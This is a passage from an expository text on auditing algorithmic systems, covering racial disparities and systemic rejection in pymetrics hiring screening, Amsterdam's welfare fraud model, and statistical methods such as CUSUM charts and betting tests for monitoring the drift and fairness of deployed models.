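*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) had enough data to detect quite small gaps. The study analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Applicants played 12 or 16 computer games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the remaining applicants as rejected, since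 employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at them.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above 0.8. The vendor's own researchers had published a similar result earlier.

American guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

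Testing hundreds of positions produces some significant results by chance, so the analysis used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the m positions from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the largest k for which the p-value at rank k is at most 0.05 × k / m, and flags every position up to that rank. On average, false alarms then make up at most 5% of the flagged positions.

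| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Recommendations lost, compared with the most favoured group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

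Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the figure of 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications. The summary explains the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the log might look like this:

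| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 325 of 500 (65%) | 1.08 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Both pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 515 of 1,000 (51.5%) | 0.94 |

The finance job falls below the four-fifths threshold, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the pooled ratio looks harmless. The pooled ratio also depends on which jobs people apply for. If 800 of the 1,000 Black applicants had chosen the warehouse job, with the same pass rates, 59.6% would have passed overall. Black applicants would then have the higher pooled pass rate, although the gap in finance would be unchanged.

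In the real data, pooling mostly diluted the large gaps. At the 82 flagged positions, Black applicants lost about 29 recommendations for every 100 applications. Spread over all their applications, that loss is 7.5 per 100. If the favoured group's recommendation rate is 58%, the pooled ratio falls below 0.8 only when the gap exceeds 11.7 points. Grouping positions by occupation hid the gaps almost as much, with only architecture and engineering jobs still having ratios below 0.8. Yet the official example for New York City's bias audit law appears to merge data across positions and employers.

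The position-by-position method compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several noisy rates is usually best partly by luck. This lowers the ratios and so exaggerates the gaps, especially for small groups, though the significance test limits this effect. It may explain part of why Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and Black men 35%, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole.

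Testing each position separately can also miss a small gap that occurs everywhere. Suppose a vendor screens for 100 employers, and at each of them 50% of 200 men and 48% of 200 women pass. No employer comes near the threshold, and hardly any of the gaps will be statistically significant. A stratified analysis calculates the gap within each position and then averages the gaps. Here the average would be based on 20,000 people per group and would be about four standard errors from zero. An auditor looking for gradual harm should probably run this analysis as well as the separate tests, since a gap can be missed both when all the data are pooled and when each position is tested alone.

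These findings do not establish that the employers broke the law, which also depends on whether the screening served a business need and whether a less discriminatory method was available. The study also does not identify the cause of the disparities. In the interview *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may well play it more cautiously than someone who has never missed a meal. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vendor's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

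### Rejection by every employer

A log that follows people across employers can reveal a harm that no single employer's records show: systemic rejection, in which every decision maker a person applies to rejects them. Suppose the same people apply to four employers, and each employer rejects 70% of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, all four reject about 24% of the applicants (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the employers use the same algorithm and threshold, they all reject the same 70%. An audit of any one employer would find the same rejection rate in both cases.

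This possibility is the main worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, will tend to fail the same people. Monoculture might harm employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can make worse hires on average by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. When they share a ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, but if it ranked the candidates itself, it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated.

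In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues developed the test for whether systems fail the same people more often than chance would predict. It compares how often the systems all fail together with the rate expected if they failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. In one of their datasets, commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed to recognise 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of spoken digits. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

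Bommasani and colleagues applied the same test to the hiring data, using the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. If every position had rejected the average share of 42% and the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The observed rate was above the independence baseline for every number of applications. It was 4% among people who applied to exactly ten positions, but that group had only 522 people, so the figure represents about 20 of them.

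Some of the overlap results from how the system worked. The vendor stored game results and reused them for 330 days, so applicants who applied again within that time did not take a second test. Also, 42 models were each used by more than one employer, and an applicant's score from a shared model was the same at every employer that used it.

The researchers also asked what would happen if people applied more widely. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But when each person applied only to positions that had attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent.

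A high rate of shared rejection doesn't prove that shared algorithms caused it. If some applicants are less suitable, competent employers deciding independently will also tend to reject the same people. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of systemic rejection there was close to what independent decisions would produce. For four applications, the expected rate was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%.

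This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make independent employers agree. Real applicants differ much more in quality. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that having no outside measure of applicants' quality limits their finding on shared rejection, but not the one on adverse impact.

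*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that both accuracy and shared bias lead language models to agree. Ten models chose between invented job applicants, before and after the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but systemic rejection rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The trained models were also 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and their systemic rejection rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't all be due to accuracy.

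The most serious objection is that monoculture may not leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

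The objection holds for a single round of hiring, but gradual harm depends on what happens to the same people over time. Suppose all 100 people compete again every year. A fixed shared ranking leaves the same ten jobless each year. If the firms used new random rankings each year, each person's chance of being jobless three years in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Unemployment is 10% either way, so an auditor would see the difference only in records that follow individuals. Real rankings lie between these extremes, since employers agree about some candidates for good reasons.

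### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

An auditor can measure a gap precisely and still miss the harm if the log records the wrong outcome. In the classic case, a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, the algorithm predicted the future cost of a patient's care and used that cost as a measure of need. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

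Suppose White patients with three chronic illnesses cost $6,000 a year, equally ill Black patients cost $4,500, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $5,000. If the predictions were perfectly accurate for both groups, an auditor who compared them with actual costs would find no bias. She would discover that the programme excludes equally ill Black patients only by looking at a separate measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses.

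The hiring study has a milder version of this limit. Its log records which applicants the screening recommended, but not how employers used those recommendations, who was hired, or how well they did the job.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's welfare office took more care than most to choose a suitable outcome and test for bias, but its results still changed once the system went live. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and selected which ones staff would investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include gender, nationality or age.

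Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
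| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last against Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because the underlying rates differ. The figures imply that investigators judged 60% of non-Dutch applications to warrant investigation, but 47% of Dutch ones. When such rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise all four measures. The rates may themselves reflect bias, since they depend on investigators' judgement.

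The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group, because a needless investigation can be stressful and delay payments. On this measure, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

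To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those from applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in tests. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

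In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot that November and returned to the caseworkers, whose errors had been skewed against the same groups.

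Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would be statistically significant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. That would have helped show how much of the reversal was chance, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

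### Incomplete logs

Many logs don't record which groups people belong to. In the hiring study, 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to underestimate adverse impact, because they could not count those applicants and had to exclude positions where too few applicants had a recorded race. An underestimate is likely if people who report their race fare much like those who don't, but no one can check this from the data.

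Auditors sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes shrink the apparent gap. If two groups are the same size and the method labels 80% of each correctly, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6 points. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this. If the error rate is unknown, it is usually better to ask a random sample of applicants their race. An independent body can hold the answers so that the employer never sees them.

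A log may also lack outcomes for the people the system rejected. The remedy is similar to the bank's random approvals of borderline borrowers. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the screening and see how they do, and to repeat this regularly because jobs change faster than algorithms.

If an employer let through 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants and 20 turned out to be suitable, it could estimate that it had wrongly rejected 400, with a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 540. Comparing two groups would require sampling several hundred people from each. The method is easier to justify in hiring than in welfare, where sampling people the model didn't flag means investigating some who have done nothing wrong.

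Getting the log is often the hardest problem. The hiring study was possible because pymetrics chose to share its data. Under the agreement, the company could review the paper for 30 days but could remove only confidential information. The agreement also barred the researchers from passing the data on and required them to delete it when their access ended in December 2025, so other researchers cannot easily check the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give researchers data.

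When privacy law prevents an agency from sharing records, auditors can also send their code to the agency to run. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists did this in Amsterdam, where the city ran their code on the real records and returned only totals. This protected the applicants, but the journalists had to trust that the city had run the tests correctly. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures. However, when the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

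## Continuous monitoring of a system in use

Amsterdam's welfare model passed its bias tests but then behaved differently on live applications. The city discovered this only because it kept measuring during the pilot. Continuous monitoring makes such measurement permanent. The operator updates the analysis whenever new records arrive, instead of analysing a log once.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every night a program collects the day's predictions and any newly known outcomes, then updates a statistic such as the share of sepsis cases the model flagged. If the statistic crosses a threshold, the program sends an alarm and somebody investigates.

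Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the basic alarm rule as an inequality:

current performance < performance at validation − tolerance

The baseline comes from validation, the test before release, so it stays fixed. If outcomes are still unknown, a hospital can compare recent inputs or predictions with earlier ones instead.

### What can change after release

Most of the terms in this table come from *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group at the UK's medical devices regulator. "Fairness drift" appears in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

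| Type | What changes | Example | Data needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs | A clinic starts to see older patients | Inputs |
| Target drift | How common the outcome is | A pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia | Outcomes |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and outcomes | Doctors adopt new criteria for diagnosing diabetes | Inputs and matching outcomes |
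| Fairness drift | The gap between groups | Accuracy falls faster for women than for men | Predictions, outcomes and each person's group |

A change in inputs can lower accuracy even if the model works as well as ever for each kind of patient. Suppose it is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 85% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The effect can also be abrupt. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast screening system that called back three times as many women after a software update to the X-ray equipment subtly altered the images.

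Concept drift is harder to see because the inputs may look the same as before, and a monitor that checks only inputs will then miss it. For example, if doctors lower the blood sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes, some patients who used to count as healthy now count as ill.

A gap in accuracy between groups can open while overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in both the majority and the minority group. A year later, it is right for 91% of the majority, who make up nine-tenths of patients, and 81% of the minority, so overall accuracy is still 90%.

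Auditors can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone which type of drift caused it, and several types can occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then whether doctors are labelling cases differently. Working out how much each cause contributed remains an open problem.

### The cumulative sum chart

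The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart comes from factory quality control. It adds up small excesses that would each pass for noise:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S reaches h

Here x is the latest measurement, k is an allowance for normal variation, and S starts at zero. Suppose staff at the benefits office recheck 100 random decisions a month and normally find two wrongful refusals. They want to catch a rise to four, so they set k halfway, at 3, and h at 5.

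| Month | Wrongful refusals (x) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The chart raises the alarm because the high months come close together. No month is alarming on its own, since even at the normal error rate about one month in 20 would have five or more wrongful refusals by chance. The chart resets S to zero whenever it would go negative, because otherwise a few good years would push S far below zero, which could hide a later rise.

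Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table gives approximate averages for monthly readings whose random variation has a standard deviation of 1, with k = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Months until a false alarm | Months to detect a rise of 1 | Months to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |

Raising h from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only four months. But it delays detection of the smaller rise, which is typical of gradual harm, by almost two years. The best value of h also depends on how many charts the operator runs. A hospital with 50 independent charts would get a false alarm every two or three months at h = 3, and about every 19 months at h = 5.

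These averages hold only if the operator knows how much the readings normally vary. *KAISEN* applied CUSUM charts to gaps between groups of simulated patients and found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients the simulation produced than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore fail at another.

Patients also differ in how sick they are to begin with. In a simple risk-adjusted chart, a death adds 1 minus the patient's predicted risk of dying, and a survival subtracts the predicted risk. A death therefore adds 0.98 if the predicted risk was 2%, but only 0.60 if it was 40%. Researchers have run a related sequential test on old death records from the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol and from the practice of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. *When evaluation becomes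 intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites that work and proposes similar charts for AI programs that grade the output of other clinical AI. Clinicians would recheck a random sample of the grades, and the chart would track how often they disagreed with the program.

### How a moving baseline hides a decline

A baseline that moves every month can hide a slow rise in errors, as it did at the benefits office. Comparing months that are further apart doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.005 a month. The hospital compares each month with the one three months earlier and tolerates a drop of 0.02. The drop is never more than 0.015, so the alarm never sounds, although accuracy is down to 0.68 after two years.

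The table compares this rule with two others. One uses a fixed baseline of 0.80 and the same tolerance of 0.02. The other is a CUSUM chart in which x is the shortfall from 0.80, k is 0.01 and h is 0.10.

| Month | Accuracy | Drop over three months | Shortfall from 0.80 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.025 (alarm) | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.760 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.105 (alarm) |
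| 24 | 0.680 | 0.015 | 0.120 | – |

The fixed baseline looks better than the CUSUM chart only because the example has no noise. If the hospital measures accuracy on 400 patients a month, the standard error is 0.02, and a fixed limit of 0.78 would produce a false alarm about one month in six. The CUSUM chart would produce one about every 940 months. A single-month limit with equally rare false alarms would be about 0.739. Accuracy would typically fall below that limit around month ten, about two months after the chart signals the decline.

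With that much noise, the three-month comparison would also trigger alarms, but they would be of little use. They would occur in about 43% of months during the decline and 24% of months with no decline, so staff would have good reason to ignore them.

The same failure can happen when a company keeps updating its model. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The term comes from drug trials, where each drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before. They consider a rule that accepts an update if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the others. Suppose a test catches 90% of cancers and the margin is one percentage point. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points, in exchange for slightly fewer false positives, would leave it catching 81%.

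Comparing every update with the original model keeps the figure from falling below 89%. But if earlier updates had raised it to 95%, this rule would still allow it to fall back to 89%. Under either rule, a company that submits enough bad updates will eventually get one through by chance. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that bio-creep was common under simple policies like these, and that policies that limit errors across the whole series of tests controlled it without blocking many good updates.

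*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding when to release updated medical models. One of the models outlines brain tumours in real scans, and its score measures the overlap with experts' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The system rejects any version that scores below 0.676 or below the last released version. The seventh version scored 0.742 and passed. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and the system rejected them all.

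Afdideh and colleagues also tried tolerating small drops in score. Once the tolerance exceeded about 0.019, the eighth version passed and became the new reference, and the other four then passed too. The last version scored 0.044 below the seventh, more than twice the tolerance. Scores varied widely between patients, so some of these differences may be noise, but the example shows that a small tolerance can allow a much larger total decline when the reference moves down with each release.

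### A betting test for two groups

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, extend the idea behind the betting test for complaints to a direct comparison of two groups. The auditor again starts with $1, this time betting that a lender treats men and women differently. After each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, the money changes as follows:

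new money = old money × (1 + λ(a − b))

Here a is 1 if the lender approved the man and 0 if not, b is the same for the woman, and λ is the size of the bet. Raising the alarm at $20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however often the auditor checks. With λ = 0.2, the first six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | $1.00 |
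| 2 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Refused | 1.0 | $1.20 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.44 |
| 5 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | $1.15 |
| 6 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.38 |

If the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the money reaches $20 after about 100 pairs. If the rates are 50% and 48%, a bet of 0.2 is too large and the money tends to shrink. Even with the best bet, 0.04, the alarm would take about 7,500 pairs. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with no bet and adjust λ between −0.5 and 0.5 as decisions arrive. A negative λ is a bet that the lender favours women.

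An auditor who doesn't care about tiny gaps can subtract a tolerance from each difference, but this lengthens the wait. If the true gap is three points and the tolerance is one, only two points remain to be detected, and the test takes more than twice as long. Auditors can also use records that over-represent some people, such as those from one region, by weighting each decision so that the records match the population, though this also lengthens the wait.

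Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a standard test on credit, census and health insurance data. When they repeated the standard test on each new batch without correcting for the repetition, it sometimes detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With the correction, it was slower than the betting test. The betting test also kept its false alarm rate under control when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds.

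Long periods of fair treatment can make the test slower to detect a later gap. Suppose the lender approves 50% of both groups for 500 pairs. With λ fixed at 0.2, the auditor's money typically shrinks to less than one cent. If a gap of 60% to 40% then opens, the alarm takes about 270 pairs instead of 100. Adjustable bets reduce the loss because they tend to stay small while the groups look alike. A CUSUM chart avoids the problem by never falling below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. The betting test limits that risk to 5% however long it runs. An auditor who expects years of fair treatment before a problem appears may therefore prefer the chart, while one preparing a legal case may prefer the betting test's stronger guarantee.

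### Testing many streams at once

A vendor that screens applicants for 100 employers must monitor 100 streams of decisions. The usual method runs a betting test on each stream and raises the threshold for an alarm to allow for the number of tests. With 250 streams and a 1% overall risk of a false alarm, the bets on a single stream must turn $1 into $25,000 to trigger an alarm.

That works if the harm is concentrated in one stream. If it is spread thinly, every stream might hold slightly more than $1 and none would come near $25,000. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) analyses multiplying the streams' money together instead. If each of the 250 streams holds $1.02, the product is about $141, which exceeds the $100 that a single 1% test requires.

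Multiplication fails in the opposite case. If one stream holds $25,000 and the other 249 have drifted down to 95 cents each, the product is about seven cents. Bharti and colleagues therefore use a balanced test, which adds half the average of the streams to half their product and raises the alarm when the total reaches $100.

They tested the methods on 250 simulated streams:

| Streams with a problem | Standard method | Product | Balanced test |
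|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Among the fastest | No alarm after 1,000 steps | Almost as fast as the standard method |
| 30% | Roughly 140–200 steps | About the same | About the same |
| 75% | Slower | Within about 50 steps | Almost as fast as the product |

The researchers found the same pattern when they tested a medical AI model on ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to retinal scans. The model's predictions were noticeably biased on eight of the ten, and the product and balanced tests detected the bias first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every kind except colon images, the standard method was again among the fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

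Suppose each of the vendor's 100 employers approves 50% of men and 48% of women, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the auditor already knew the best bet, the product of the 100 streams would trigger an alarm after about 75 pairs of decisions at each employer. The standard method, which triggers an alarm when the first stream reaches $2,000, would typically take about 5,400 pairs at each. The real gain would be much smaller, because the auditor has to learn the best bet separately for each stream, and having more streams doesn't speed up that learning.

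Multiplying also requires the streams to be independent. If the same applicants appear in several streams, one run of bad luck counts several times. An alarm also doesn't show which streams are responsible. The auditor still has to find them, which may be impossible if each contains only a trace of the harm.

### What clinical studies have detected

Medicine has the most evidence on monitoring, although much of it comes from replaying old data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 retinal images from screening for diabetic eye disease. Its diagnostic model caught between 50% and 79% of cases that needed a referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity. A clinic whose patient mix changed could therefore get much worse results from the same model.

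A second network was trained to detect such changes by telling images in the original mix from images in the new one. If it does better than guessing on images it has not seen, the mix has changed. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the method caught every simulated shift towards patients with other eye conditions and every shift in image quality. Even with 30,000 training images, it caught only 79% of shifts to patients of one sex.

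How hard a shift is to detect is a poor guide to how much it matters. The diagnostic model caught 66% of cases needing referral in both women and men, so missing the shift in patients' sex would have done little harm. The easily detected shift towards patients with other eye conditions raised the share of cases caught from 66% to 82%, though overall accuracy fell. A hospital can use an input monitor to decide when to look more closely, but not to determine whether patients are worse off.

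AEGIS illustrates how much data an input monitor may need. For a sepsis model, it compares 34 features of each new batch of patients with those of a reference group and calculates the share that differ significantly. Afdideh and colleagues set the first warning at 30% and tested the monitor on data from real patients at two hospitals, using batches of different sizes, with 100 of each size from each hospital.

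| Patients per batch | Warnings for the second hospital | False warnings for the first hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 0% |

A clinic with 50 such patients a month would need ten months to fill a batch of 500. But the scores already separated the two hospitals perfectly at 100 patients, so a lower threshold would have worked much sooner. There were no false warnings in 100 batches, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

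*AEGIS* assesses separately whether a new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe. The system approves the new version, approves it conditionally, sends it for clinical review or rejects it, and can raise a separate alarm about the version in use. In the sepsis trial, one new version caught 70.2% of cases. A rule with only a minimum would have approved it, since the minimum for avoiding review was 66%, but the system sent it for review because it was 2.1 points below the fixed reference.

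Afdideh and colleagues designed the later sepsis scenarios to trigger particular responses, so those scenarios show that the rules work as written, not how often they would catch real problems. The drift score covers only inputs, one feature at a time, so it would miss a change in how the features relate to the disease. In another scenario, a batch of abnormal data triggered an alarm about the old version, and the system approved a new version at the same time. The approval was based on a fixed set of earlier patients, so it was weak evidence that the new version would work on data like the abnormal batch. A fixed test set keeps the baseline from moving, but it can gradually stop resembling the patients the model is used for.

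The best evidence on gaps between groups comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 1.7 million operations on American veterans. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

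Accuracy fell over time in all three original models. In the pneumonia model, it fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration helped both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Recalibration returned this gap to about its original size in the readmission model, reduced the increase in the death model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

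Fairness also depended on the measure. The pneumonia model's predicted risks matched outcomes better for men than for women, and this gap narrowed only because the predictions for men got worse. Recalibration then helped men more and restored the gap. About 91% of the patients were men, so updates that aim at overall performance will mostly reflect how the model does for men. An operator needs to chart each group's results as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink when predictions get worse for the better-served group.

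A monitor can also miss a decline by tracking the wrong kind of accuracy. Guan and colleagues describe models for acute kidney injury that ranked patients by risk about equally well for nine years while the predicted risks became unreliable. If every patient's true risk halves, the ranking stays the same, but a patient whose predicted risk is 20% now has a true risk of 10%. Doctors who treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk would then treat too many people.

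### Late outcomes and prevented outcomes

Accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known, which can take years. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose makers were checking each result against doctors' diagnoses over the 30 months after the test. If the accuracy of such a test fell by 0.005 each month, it would have fallen by 0.15 by the time the outcomes for the first month's patients were complete.

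While they wait for outcomes, hospitals can track inputs and predictions, or ask clinicians to review a random sample of cases. A policy brief from Stanford HAI describes another approach for software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Five independent models examine the same scan, and their level of agreement with the main model indicates how far a radiologist should trust it. This method doesn't require outcomes, but it can miss mistakes that all the models share, and different models often make the same mistakes.

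Monitoring is harder when staff act on a prediction and prevent the outcome, as in the earlier example of job training for people expected to stay unemployed. Suppose the sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, and misses 10 others who develop it. Early treatment prevents half of the 40 cases.

| | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
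| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model had flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but it looks much less accurate in the hospital where it saves people. If nurses later stop responding to its warnings, both measures of accuracy will recover while patients fare worse. Retraining the model on the hospital's records could do further harm, because the new version may learn that patients with those warning signs are fairly safe.

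Treatment can also change patients' measurements and doctors' habits, so Rotalinti and colleagues use sepsis to illustrate how hard it is to separate one kind of drift from another. Withholding some warnings at random would show what happens without them, but few hospitals could justify that for a disease that kills quickly. Hospitals can at least record who received treatment and when, and track deaths and complications alongside accuracy. Random withholding is much easier to justify for lower-risk tools, such as appointment reminders.

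### Alarms that nobody acts on

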